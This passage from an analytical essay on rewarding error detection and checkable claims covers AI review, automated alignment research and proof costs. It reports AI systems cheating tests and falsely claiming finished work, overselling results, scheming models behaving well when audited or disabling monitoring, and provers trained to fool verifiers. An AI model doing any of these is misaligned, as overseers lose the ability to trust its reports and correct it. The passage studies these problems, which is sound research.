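University of Bern's *ERROR* explains that the programme chooses papers for their importance or for the value of replicating them, and then finds suitable reviewers. The reviewers examine the study materials, data and code as well as the paper. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* and Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers* give the payments:

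- A reviewer gets up to 1,000 Swiss francs for each paper.
- The reviewer also gets a bonus for any errors, up to 2,500 francs for one serious enough to require a major correction or a retraction.
- The authors get 250 francs for preparing files and answering questions.

Authors can earn more if their work proves reliable. The organisers expect most papers to contain some errors and don't think a minor one cancels a paper's contribution. Scaling the bonus by the severity of errors also helps a payer, because a reviewer who finds a wrong digit in an appendix hasn't refuted the claim.

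The programme is small, with a budget of 250,000 francs over four years. Counting only the fees listed above, that would cover 200 papers if reviewers found nothing, or about 67 if they earned the maximum bonus every time. By comparison, Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid over $17 million for software flaws in a single year. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues say they want to learn from the programme how common errors are and whether paying people to find them is worth the cost.

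ERROR can examine a paper only if its authors agree, because only they can supply the data and code. Authors who suspect a problem can refuse, so the papers ERROR examines may be better than average. Scrutiny weighting would discourage refusal, since an unchecked claim earns no reward. A checkability condition would also require the data and code in advance.

A researcher can also offer bounties without a programme like ERROR. Arslan's *Bug Bounty Program* offers €10 for a coding error in his own work that changes a number in a supplement. He promises to pay within two months or argue that the report was wrong, which leaves him to judge the complaint.

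Bounties can also attract too many bad reports. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* says that AI has greatly increased the work of filtering out invalid bug reports. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the cURL software project, ended its cash rewards in January 2026. Research is probably more vulnerable, because a working attack can often demonstrate a software flaw, while experts may disagree about whether a choice of analysis is an error.

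A bounty alone also gives reviewers little reason to read carefully if serious errors are rare. If one paper in 50 has a serious error and a careful reader finds it 60% of the time, a 2,500-franc bonus is worth an average of 30 francs per paper. ERROR's base fee covers the reviewer's time but doesn't depend on how carefully they read. A payer could plant serious errors in one paper in five and pay the same bonus for finding them. Careful reading would then earn about 300 francs more per paper, and the payer would get a running estimate of each reviewer's d.

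### Many checks that add up to little

Once checks are worth money, authors will look for easy ones. The formula gives about 26 independent checks with d = 0.1 the same weight as three with d = 0.6. An agent could order 26 quick reviews in a few minutes, but they would almost certainly not be independent. Litvak ran the main models three times on the same papers, and the repeats found no additional errors. He notes that he could have varied the settings more. Even so, a payer should count repeated runs of one model as a single check unless they have been shown to find different errors.

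Even if the weak checks were independent, they would reject many true claims. Suppose every check rejects 5% of true claims. Three strong checks would then reject 14% of true claims, and 26 weak ones would reject 74%. A claim that survived the 26 weak checks would also have only a 0.80 probability of being true, compared with 0.93 for one that survived the three strong checks.

Litvak's results show that different models also share blind spots. If the 11 systems he lists had missed errors independently, together they would have missed about one error in 6,500. They actually missed seven in 100. Pooling still helped, since the best system alone missed 29 in 100, but the 11 systems did only slightly better than two independent reviewers, each as good as the best system, would have done.

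Shared blind spots put a ceiling on belief. If every available reviewer misses a share s of false claims, then no number of reviews can raise the belief above

p / (p + (1 − p)s)

With a prior of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.93 if s is 7% and 0.83 if s is 20%. A payer who ignores this ceiling will keep paying for reviews that can't add anything. A different kind of reviewer helps more, such as a person who asks for missing information or a program that re-runs the analysis. Independent proof kernels serve the same purpose in mathematics.

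*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and having them record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. Agreement between them is then stronger evidence, though models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text.

A reviewer may find 60% of planted errors in a stranger's paper but overlook the errors in a friend's, so the measured d would be far too high for the review that determines the reward. The payer should therefore assign the reviewers and test them on papers they can't tell apart from those being reviewed for a reward.

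### Errors where nobody looks

An agent can also leave the reviewers alone and put its errors where they are less likely to be found. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61.3% of all the planted errors in the astrophysics papers, but only 18.2% of those in citations. A payer who used the overall figure would think that surviving the check had raised a claim's probability of being true from 0.5 to 0.72. If the agent's errors were all in how it described other people's results, the correct probability would be 0.55, and the payer would be paying more than four times what the check was worth.

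This could happen without the agent planning it, because training would favour whichever errors went unpunished, as it does with hacks that a monitor misses. Omissions are the obvious candidates. In one of Litvak's papers, he removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that either was missing.

A payer can reduce the problem by estimating d separately for each type of error and basing the reward on the lowest estimate among the errors that could invalidate the claim. For omissions, going back to a gate would be simpler. If every submission must list all its measures, exclusions and runs, a program can reject any that lacks the list. The list may still be false, but a reviewer could find a false entry by checking it.

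### AI systems that cite one another

A claim can seem well checked when nobody has tested it. One AI system publishes a result, another repeats it in a review of the field, and a third finds both papers and treats them as agreeing. Neither of the later systems ran an experiment, so the detection probability d of each citation is zero, and the payer's belief in the claim should not change. If the payer mistakes five such citations for independent checks with d = 0.3, it will raise its estimate of the probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.86.

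In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that AI research systems are prone to this because the literature they read already favours positive results. He estimates that about 92% of published psychology hypotheses are reported as successes, while about 36% of the findings in a well-known set of 100 studies replicated. A reviewer that took its prior from the published record would start at 0.92 and reach 0.97 after a single check with d = 0.6. A reviewer that started at 0.36 would reach 0.58 after the same check.

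The bias may grow as the text passes from one system to another. Search tools tend to return papers that support a hypothesis, language models turn mixed evidence into a tidy account, and automated reviewers favour confident writing. Chauhan multiplies rough factors for these stages, 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2, to get an amplification of about 2.2. He took the factors from related research and did not measure them in a working AI research system, so the figure is an illustration of how small biases could compound, not an estimate. If the resulting papers become sources or training data for later systems, the bias can grow again.

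Payers can avoid rewarding this kind of confirmation by checking that each supporting paper reports its own test. A paper with no new run, dataset or proof adds nothing to n. Two papers that analyse the same dataset count as partly the same check, since a fault in the data would affect both.

### Sound work that nobody examines

Under scrutiny weighting, a claim that nobody checks has n = 0 and earns no reward, even if it is true. Attention depends heavily on fame. Dozens of people compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within about a day, while most of the 419 OpenAI manuscripts without a Lean proof may wait a long time for a careful reader. If authors can earn a reward only by attracting reviewers, they will choose fashionable questions and put effort into publicity.

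Cheap AI review could give every claim at least one check. GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about $0.30 per paper. At that price, one pass over the 419 manuscripts would cost about $126, though long proofs would probably cost more to review than psychology papers. But AI reviewers raise many false objections to mathematics, so people would still have to confirm any reported error before the payer treated a manuscript as refuted.

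Törnberg proposes another option, a journal for AI agents in which their operators earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit papers. Submissions that need more evaluation require more credits. He also wants journals to judge whether a finding is sound separately from whether it is important, so that a correct but dull result can still pass. He expects some operators to collude or write superficial reviews to collect credits, and suggests reviewing the reviews as well.

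If the payer can afford only a few good reviews, it can sample claims at random, as it could with predicted results, and scale up the payments and deductions to compensate. Every author's average reward stays the same as under full review, whether or not the subject is fashionable. An agent that submits thousands of claims will end up close to that average, but a person who publishes one paper a year will usually get nothing. Random review therefore suits training AI agents better than human careers.

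## Alignment questions that a strict condition would leave unpaid

More review helps only if reviewers can recognise errors. In alignment research they often can't, which makes it the hardest case for coverage. A strict checkability condition would allow rewards for many useful alignment results, but not for an answer to whether a model is safe to release.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan for handing such questions to AI agents. Each generation of agents would do the research needed to judge the next. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues leave aside the danger that the agents sabotage the research, and argue that even agents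 with no such intention could convince a laboratory that a dangerous model is safe.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The argument uses a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, discussed in a 2024 post. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, lack such criteria.

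Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can reliably tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down the rule they use. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium thought to carry light. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted it despite a lack of evidence, and the field gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

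Alignment research has many such tasks because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. Someone trying to make a model better at mathematics can train it, test it on a benchmark and adjust the training. The equivalent test for alignment would measure whether a deployed model does harm when it has the chance. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, probes that read a model's internal activity, and "model organisms", which are models in which researchers deliberately create a fault to study it. A proxy can produce a crisp number, but deciding what that number implies about a more capable model is a fuzzy task.

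### Ten sound papers and a wrong conclusion

A safety assessment also has to combine many results. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each reporting that the next model passed a test for scheming. The laboratory starts out thinking that the model is as likely to be scheming as not. A model that isn't scheming always passes, while a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, the probability that the model is scheming falls to

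0.5¹⁰ / (1 + 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and if it is, a scheming model will pass every test. The probability of scheming is then

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) / (1 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 9.2%

This is more than 90 times higher. Running another hundred tests based on the same theory would lower it only to 9.1%, much as shared blind spots limit what extra reviewers can add. Each paper may still have reported its result accurately. A payer who rewarded every accurate paper would pay for all ten, and nobody would earn anything for noticing that they share a theory.

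The numbers here are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues give the same kind of example, and in practice nobody would know the 10% figure. Agents share training data and weights, human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods. Some of these links are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique. Others exist only across a group of papers, so comparing them in pairs would miss them. Links can also appear suddenly. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that relies on models being unable to do this will fail at once. A laboratory could simplify the problem by relying on a few key papers, but it would then have to trust the judgement of whoever chose them.

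### Why review misses the errors that remain

People also make errors in alignment research, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to find, mainly because of how developers train the agents. Like survival reward, training on human approval discourages only the errors that people notice.

Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested. A person would probably avoid this, and a reviewer who noticed it could fix it in seconds. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent's writing style could reveal the test without anyone noticing. As agents improve, some of their arguments may depend on concepts that no person can follow. They will also produce far more work, so reviewers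 will have less time for each paper.

Many of the errors that current models make are fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. But the developers could measure these rates only because they knew the tasks were impossible. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for judgements about what an alignment experiment implies, so the claim that AI systems make more hidden errors than people do is still a prediction.

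At present, people usually choose the measure and agents try to score better on it, as in Anthropic's April study of automated alignment researchers. If agents started designing the measures too, such errors would do more harm, because a flaw in a measure affects all the research that uses it.

### Results that are unsafe to test

In most sciences, researchers eventually find hidden errors by trying things out. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note written for the institute's alignment team, explains why this may not work for alignment. It describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to a patient directly tests whether it works, but the patient may die if it fails. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe but less informative.

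Developers who want a model to make money can reward it for the value of a virtual trading wallet, then a real one, then a whole company. Each step is riskier, but they can survive a failure and learn from it. The most direct test of alignment would be to release a superintelligent model (one far more capable than people) and see whether it causes a catastrophe, but nobody could correct the model afterwards.

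A claim can be precise and still be impossible to reward safely. A payer could write a forecasting question about the claim "This model will not try to seize power when it could succeed", because it has a clear outcome. But to resolve the question, somebody would have to give the model a chance to seize power successfully.

Griffin's main open question is whether safe and fairly direct tests exist. He says the answer depends partly on how much models change from one generation to the next. A test on today's model is good evidence about tomorrow's if the changes are gradual, but it may be very weak evidence if they are sudden.

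### Six claims and the conditions they could meet

Here are six claims an alignment researcher might make. Debate is a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.

| Claim | Condition it could meet | What the condition leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Under stated assumptions, the honest side can always win a certain kind of debate. | A Lean proof | Whether real models and judges fit the assumptions |
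| 2. Model M said that it was probably being tested in 80 of 1,000 audits. | A recorded run | How often M noticed and didn't mention it |
| 3. A new training method halves the number of lies M tells under pressure. | A held-out test of the trained model | Whether M is as honest when nobody is testing it |
| 4. The method will work equally well on a model ten times larger by next June. | A dated prediction | Whether it will work on the models after that |
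| 5. Model M is not scheming. | None | Everything |
| 6. The laboratory should put interpretability ahead of debate. | None | Everything |

The first four claims would earn a reward under a strict condition. They are useful, and a laboratory would want many of them before releasing a model.

The opposite of claim 5 could also earn a reward. An agent that catches M secretly disabling its own monitoring can submit the transcript, and others can repeat the test. But no transcript can show that M never schemes, because a scheming model has an incentive to behave well in an audit. A strict condition therefore rewards evidence of danger but never a conclusion that a model is safe. This bias is useful to a cautious laboratory, provided that the agent can't earn the reward by contriving a scenario in which almost any model would misbehave.

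Under scrutiny weighting, the payer could give some reward for claim 5 if it knew how often the audits catch scheming. It could estimate this by auditing models that researchers have trained to scheme. But these models may not resemble real schemers, just as errors planted in papers may not resemble real errors.

Claim 6 is hard to check because, if the laboratory chooses interpretability, it never sees what the same money would have achieved if spent on debate. Bowkis and colleagues count this kind of research steering among the important fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. A payer could reward a forecast that the interpretability team will reach some goal by June, but the forecast could come true even if debate would have been the better choice.

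### How pay for measured work starves the rest

Economists have a reason to doubt that people or agents would work on claims 5 and 6 without being paid for them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought the pay would make teachers work harder. Opponents thought teachers would drill students for the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and that a fixed salary would be better. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher gave her students answers to the state tests to improve her own rating.

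Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse a worker whose burden depends only on the total attention given to all tasks, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it. They show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer has a good measure of part of the work.

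Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI agents, with a limited amount of computation in place of attention. They assume that an agent responds partly to its reward and partly to what the developer really wants. Suppose an agent has 100 units of computation. It spends *x* units on running an experiment and *y* units on working out whether the experiment answers the question. Both are equally valuable, with diminishing returns, so the value of the work is

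√x + √y

Suppose also that the agent gives equal weight to its reward and to the developer's aims, and that the reward covers only the experiment, with strength *r*. It then acts as if it were maximising

(0.5r + 0.5)√x + 0.5√y

The best split under this formula is x/y = (r + 1)², which gives:

| Strength of the reward | Running the experiment | Working out what it shows | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
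| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 94 | 6 | 12.1 |

As the reward gets stronger, the experiments improve but the work as a whole gets worse. A developer who looked only at the experiments would think the stronger reward was working.

The first row shows the effect of a fixed wage, but agents in training would do worse than it shows. A person hired on a salary already has skills and some interest in the job, while an agent gets much of both from its rewards. If the developer never rewards the agent for its experiments, the agent may not learn to run them well. An agent that cared only about its reward would put no effort into interpretation at any reward strength above zero.

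Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents use more tools. They count one aspect of quality for each tool and, at most, another for each pair of tools, since an agent can use two tools correctly and still combine them badly. If every pair counts, ten tools have 55 aspects (10 + 45) and 20 tools have 210 (20 + 190). A developer who adds one check per tool would then cover 18% of the aspects with ten tools, but under 10% with 20. This probably overstates the problem, because a single test of the final result can expose many kinds of mistake, but fuzzy research questions lack such a test.

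For a trained agent, "effort" includes the computation it uses on a task, such as the tokens that go into tuning a score or asking whether the score matters. It also includes what the agent learns, because training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For a laboratory, effort means staff time, computing power and the choice of which questions to assign. The laboratory's choices may matter more, because an agent can't work on a question it never receives, and a laboratory whose agents earn rewards only on benchmarks has a reason to assign them benchmark questions.

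One remedy is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should give the most easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A laboratory could likewise train one set of agents under a strict checkability condition and give fuzzy questions to people, or to other agents whose rewards don't depend on a score. When the tasks can't be separated, it may be better to weaken the reward for the measurable ones. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes this point about AI systems, and adds that a designer should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward if other important outcomes can't be rewarded.

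### The case for leaving a question unpaid

The best argument for a strict condition is that an unrewarded question stays visibly open, whereas people may rely on a wrong answer that was rewarded. Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways in which alignment research could fail even if no agent is scheming. Researchers may find no solution and know it, or they may wrongly think they have one. A laboratory can delay the release in the first case but has no reason to in the second.

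The strength of this defence depends on what a wrong answer would cost. Suppose an agent's unchecked answers are right 95% of the time, a right answer is worth 1, and acting on a wrong one costs L. Relying on the answers is worthwhile only if

0.95 > 0.05L

so L must be less than 19. If the laboratory picks the wrong research direction, it might waste a year, which could well be below that limit. If it releases a scheming model, the loss could be enormous. A strict condition therefore makes much more sense for claim 5 than for claim 6.

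Even for claim 5, the defence works only if the laboratory treats the question as open. It still has to decide whether to release the model, and it may have hundreds of paid results about benchmarks and audits. If nobody is responsible for asking whether those results are enough, the managers may assume they are. The laboratory could reduce this risk by listing the questions its evidence doesn't answer and paying people a fixed wage to work on them, whatever they conclude.

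### Training on checkable work and hoping it transfers

Developers might not need to reward fuzzy work at all if agents that learn to do crisp work well also get better at fuzzy work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is fairly hopeful about a plan of this sort. He divides research into three kinds:

- "Number-go-up" research tries to improve a clear measure, such as a benchmark score.
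- Normal science tests hypotheses with experiments or checks mathematics by established methods.
- Conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, relies mainly on people thinking about the question.

Much of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Carlsmith would automate that part first. AI agents could then run a huge number of experiments on how models generalise and how to supervise them, which would help people decide when to trust AI systems with conceptual work. He points out that people can evaluate how research was produced as well as the research itself. If an agent does honest, careful work wherever people can check it, and they understand how its behaviour carries over to new tasks, they have some reason to trust it where they can't check. This reasoning fails if the agent is scheming, because it could choose to do good work only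 where someone might check.

Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful. Suppose a developer wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Such designs are hard to grade, so the developer trains the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests instead. The agent may learn a lot about how models behave in those tests, but if the tests don't measure honesty properly, the training won't correct that flaw. To find out whether the skill transferred to designing experiments, the developer would still have to grade the agent's designs, which was the original problem.

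Models perform well on some fuzzy tasks, including writing, but Bowkis and colleagues don't think this shows that skills transfer. People can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers have been able to train models on it directly.

The direct evidence is thin and somewhat discouraging. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult, outside ordinary programming or hard to check with a program. *benchmarking real work*, a LessWrong post, reports that models seem to do worse when people grade the results by hand, though it calls this anecdotal. Benchmarks overrepresent tasks that are easy to train on, so good results can make an agent look better at fuzzy work than it is.

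A better test would use fuzzy questions whose answers somebody already knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest finished research projects too recent to be in a model's training data, and questions that experts can judge but other people can't. A developer could train an agent on crisp tasks, then test it on these fuzzy ones. A good result would be evidence that the training transfers to questions experts can answer, but not that it transfers to questions nobody can answer.

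### Splitting a fuzzy question into checkable parts

A developer can also break a hard question into smaller ones that people find easier to judge. In debate, for example, the judge decides a single disputed step on which the rest of the argument depends, instead of assessing the whole argument.

Some steps will still be fuzzy. For example, assessing whether a model is scheming requires deciding how relevant an experiment on a model organism is, and experts may disagree about that. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

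Recombining the parts may be harder. In the ten-paper example, a judge could assess every paper correctly and still get 0.1% instead of 9.2% by multiplying the results as if they were independent. Debate avoids this problem when the argument is deductive, because the conclusion follows if every step is right. But a safety assessment combines probabilities, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods don't handle the links between them well enough.

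One proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers. A second agent would read only those papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and its accuracy would be the first agent's score. People would then have much less to read and fewer links to consider. This turns part of a fuzzy task into something a payer can measure. But if the original papers all share a mistaken theory, a good summary will reproduce the mistake along with their conclusions.

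### Fresh feedback from experts

When experts can judge fuzzy work but don't have time to judge all of it, a developer can train a grader to imitate them. An agent trained with this grader may learn to exploit its mistakes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether regular corrections from an expert could prevent this.

In their main alignment task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in a research project. The projects came from about 360 proposals written for two alignment research programmes. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the expert, writing a detailed report on each plan and giving it a score. The most successful method worked like this:

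1. Opus grades a first batch of plans, and a second copy of Haiku learns to grade in the same way.
2. Haiku trains on its copy's grades for a few hundred steps.
3. Opus grades a new batch of plans from the partly trained Haiku.
4. The grader learns from the new reports, and training continues.

Step 3 matters because training changes the plans, and the old reports don't cover the new weaknesses. Ye and Benton ran another version in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 graded them. They also trained each model directly on the expert's scores to find out how much improvement was possible. The table shows how much of that improvement each of the other methods achieved, and how many fewer expert reports it needed.

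| Method | Experiment plans | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Grader with no corrections | 39% | 8% |
| Expert's reports used to rewrite the grader's instructions | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer reports | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| Grader retrained on the expert's reports | 100%, with 10 times fewer | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer |

For experiment plans, rewriting the grader's instructions worked no better than leaving the grader unchanged, while retraining it worked very well. The written reports were important, because in the story task a grader that learned only from the expert's scores became easy to exploit within 200 training steps of each update.

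The work would still take human experts considerable time. The lighter of the two retraining setups for experiment plans began with 3,000 graded plans, so an expert spending 20 minutes on each would need 1,000 hours before the first correction. Ye and Benton also tested only two tasks, with one or two runs per method. A language model may also be a more consistent expert than a person.

A more basic limit is that the score measures Opus's opinion of a plan rather than how informative the experiment would have been. The method could let a developer reward a much larger amount of fuzzy work at a reasonable cost if experts reliably recognise good plans. But if experts are systematically wrong, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, the agent will learn their mistakes more efficiently. The method could help with claim 6 if experienced researchers have good judgement about research directions. It offers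 little for claim 5, since nobody has a record of correctly judging whether highly capable models are scheming.

### Can fuzzy judgement be kept separate?

This matters less if fuzzy judgement is only a small, separate part of alignment research. Leike comes close to this view. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, though it spent a good part of the year on them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has correct answers don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, which its methods rely on.

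But Leike doesn't think this will prevent AI systems from automating alignment research. Researchers have already found measures for several areas, including the share of the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong supervision and the results of automated audits. In other areas they could write a rubric, let agents optimise for it and keep refining it until it was hard to exploit. Deciding which ideas are worth pursuing takes very little of researchers' time. If agents are bad at it, they can try many ideas, discard the dull results and replicate the interesting ones several times. Leike also has a more modest goal than aligning a superintelligence directly, which is to build a model that is as good at alignment research as people are and that people can trust to do the rest. Because it would work at a human level, researchers could still read and understand what it did.

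A reply posted under Leike's essay argues that nobody can separate the fuzzy part this way. An agent that writes a new program makes dozens of judgement calls about how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns to mention. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about automated red teaming, in which agents search for bad behaviour in a model. The agents must decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the model's response. Each call may be small, but together they affect what the experiment shows.

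Leike thinks that most of these calls don't matter much, and he expects people to go on checking the important results for some time. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how many of the calls matter. If an experiment involves 50 calls that could each invalidate it, and an agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If only five calls could invalidate it, the chance is about 5%, and a person could check all five.

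Researchers spend little time on judgement, but the rest of their work can depend on it. Someone might choose an honesty test in five minutes and then spend a week running it, and the week is wasted if the test is the wrong one. Audits of AI-written papers have found programs that ran correctly but measured the wrong thing. Replication might not catch this kind of error, because copies of the same model may all make the same choice.

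Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could provide some evidence. One team would have an agent hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team, with its own AI assistance, would try to find them. If the second team found most of the errors by checking a few major decisions in each paper, Leike's plan would look more practical. If it missed many errors in minor choices about code and plots, a payer would have to allow for fuzzy judgement even in results that meet a strict condition.

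## What checking costs a developer in competition with others

Even when a claim could meet a strict condition, a developer may decide that meeting it costs too much. There are three separate costs:

- producing the artifact, such as writing a Lean proof or saving the logs of a run
- running the check, including the time people spend on whatever a program can't judge
- losing performance, if a system that has to work in a checkable way solves fewer problems

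### What a formal proof costs

In 2005, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that a person needed a 40-hour week to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations would have taken 132,800 hours to formalise, but OpenAI did it in 17. The 17 hours are presumably elapsed time, with many agents working at once, so they don't show how much money the company spent.

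In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues at Meta used about 30,000 Claude agents to formalise a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages. The agents finished in a week and wrote 130,000 lines of Lean, roughly 260 for each page of the book. The work cost about $100,000, or $200 a page. A person who took 40 hours a page would have to work for $5 an hour to match that, although Gloeckle and colleagues claim only that the cost matches or undercuts the salaries of a human team.

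Research papers cost more to formalise because they often use concepts that Mathlib lacks. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) describe Theo, a system that defines the missing concepts first. It then tries to prove well-known facts about each one, and a failure suggests that the definition is wrong. Theo formalised the main theorems of seven papers for $13,681 at per-token rates, or about $1,200 under a subscription. One paper cost $438 and another $2,481. By contrast, the search program in *VERITAS* (2026) cost less than one cent per theorem on a benchmark of 244 theorems.

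| What the AI system worked on | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Benchmark theorems | Under 1 cent each |
| University competition problems | About $5 each |
| A graduate textbook | About $300 per main theorem or definition |
| Research papers | About $1,950 each at per-token rates |

Theo saves money by not proving the results that a paper cites. It declares them as axioms and links each one to its source, much as a referee takes cited theorems on trust. Five of the seven formalisations rely on such axioms, so a gate that allowed only Lean's three standard axioms would reject them. Even though it assumes cited results, Theo found a gap in one paper's published proof.

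The prices also leave out much of the human work. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalise research in economics and computation, used tokens worth about $16,400 at list prices. The project has not yet done what the paper calls the expensive part, which is having a person who can read Lean confirm that the formal statements match the original ones. The computer's part of the check is quick by comparison. Even for the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, two of the independent checkers took less than half an hour each.

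### What it costs to repeat an experiment

Checking a proof takes far less computing than finding it, but repeating an experiment takes about as much as running it the first time. The 2,653 AI experiments in Wang, Liu and colleagues' collection averaged about 65 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, repeating an average experiment would cost about $130. Repeating it with five random seeds would cost about $650, close to the $670 per paper that IFP budgeted for its whole system of checks.

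Checking still takes little compute compared with the search. If an agent tries 50 versions of a method, a checker who repeats only the winning run needs one run to the agent's 50, though that won't show whether the version won by luck. Keeping the records takes even less. EviBound's two gates added two minutes to a 24-minute set of tasks.

### When output grows faster than review

A developer with plenty of money may still run out of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). The company reached the target in the tenth month. The load on each reviewer also doubled, and within months automated review covered more of the changes than human review did.

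This evidence comes from one company writing ordinary software, and He and colleagues caution that the size of AI's effect is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random. But research groups could easily run into the same problem. If reviewers' load doubles but their hours stay the same, each piece of work gets half as much time, and the detection probability presumably falls. Under survival reward, authors would earn twice as much in total for this less carefully checked work.

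Ma wants authors to take on more work to reduce the load on each reviewer. Along with the paper, they would submit a "blueprint", a diagram that records claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions as separate items and shows which ones support which. A reviewer could pick one claim, look only at what it depends on, and attach an objection to that exact point. The blueprint is modeled on leanblueprint, a tool that mathematicians use to split a long proof into lemmas and track which of them Lean has checked. Outside mathematics, a person would still have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

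Suppose a blueprint takes six hours to write and saves each reviewer two. It breaks even with three reviewers, but if only one person checks the paper, the net loss is four hours. AI agents could save authors time by doing much of the writing, but they could also produce a plausible blueprint for a bad paper or hide the weakest step inside one large item. Ma concedes both points and argues only that some inconsistencies are easier to find once the author has written the connections down. He has built a prototype but has not yet tested whether it saves reviewers time.

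### What a model loses by being easy to check

The first measurement of lost performance came from OpenAI. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a strong model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model, the verifier, could check. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. Each round went like this:

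1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again from the original models.

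A trick that fools the verifier in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next.

The researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It was the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human contractors with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. After the model had prover–verifier training instead, people could check its solutions as well as they could at the start, but its accuracy rose only half as much. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% with this training and 80% without it.

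In one variant, the reward was close to a survival reward, because the prover earned it for convincing the verifier whether or not its answer was correct. The prover learned to exploit the verifier, and the researchers ended each round when fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct.

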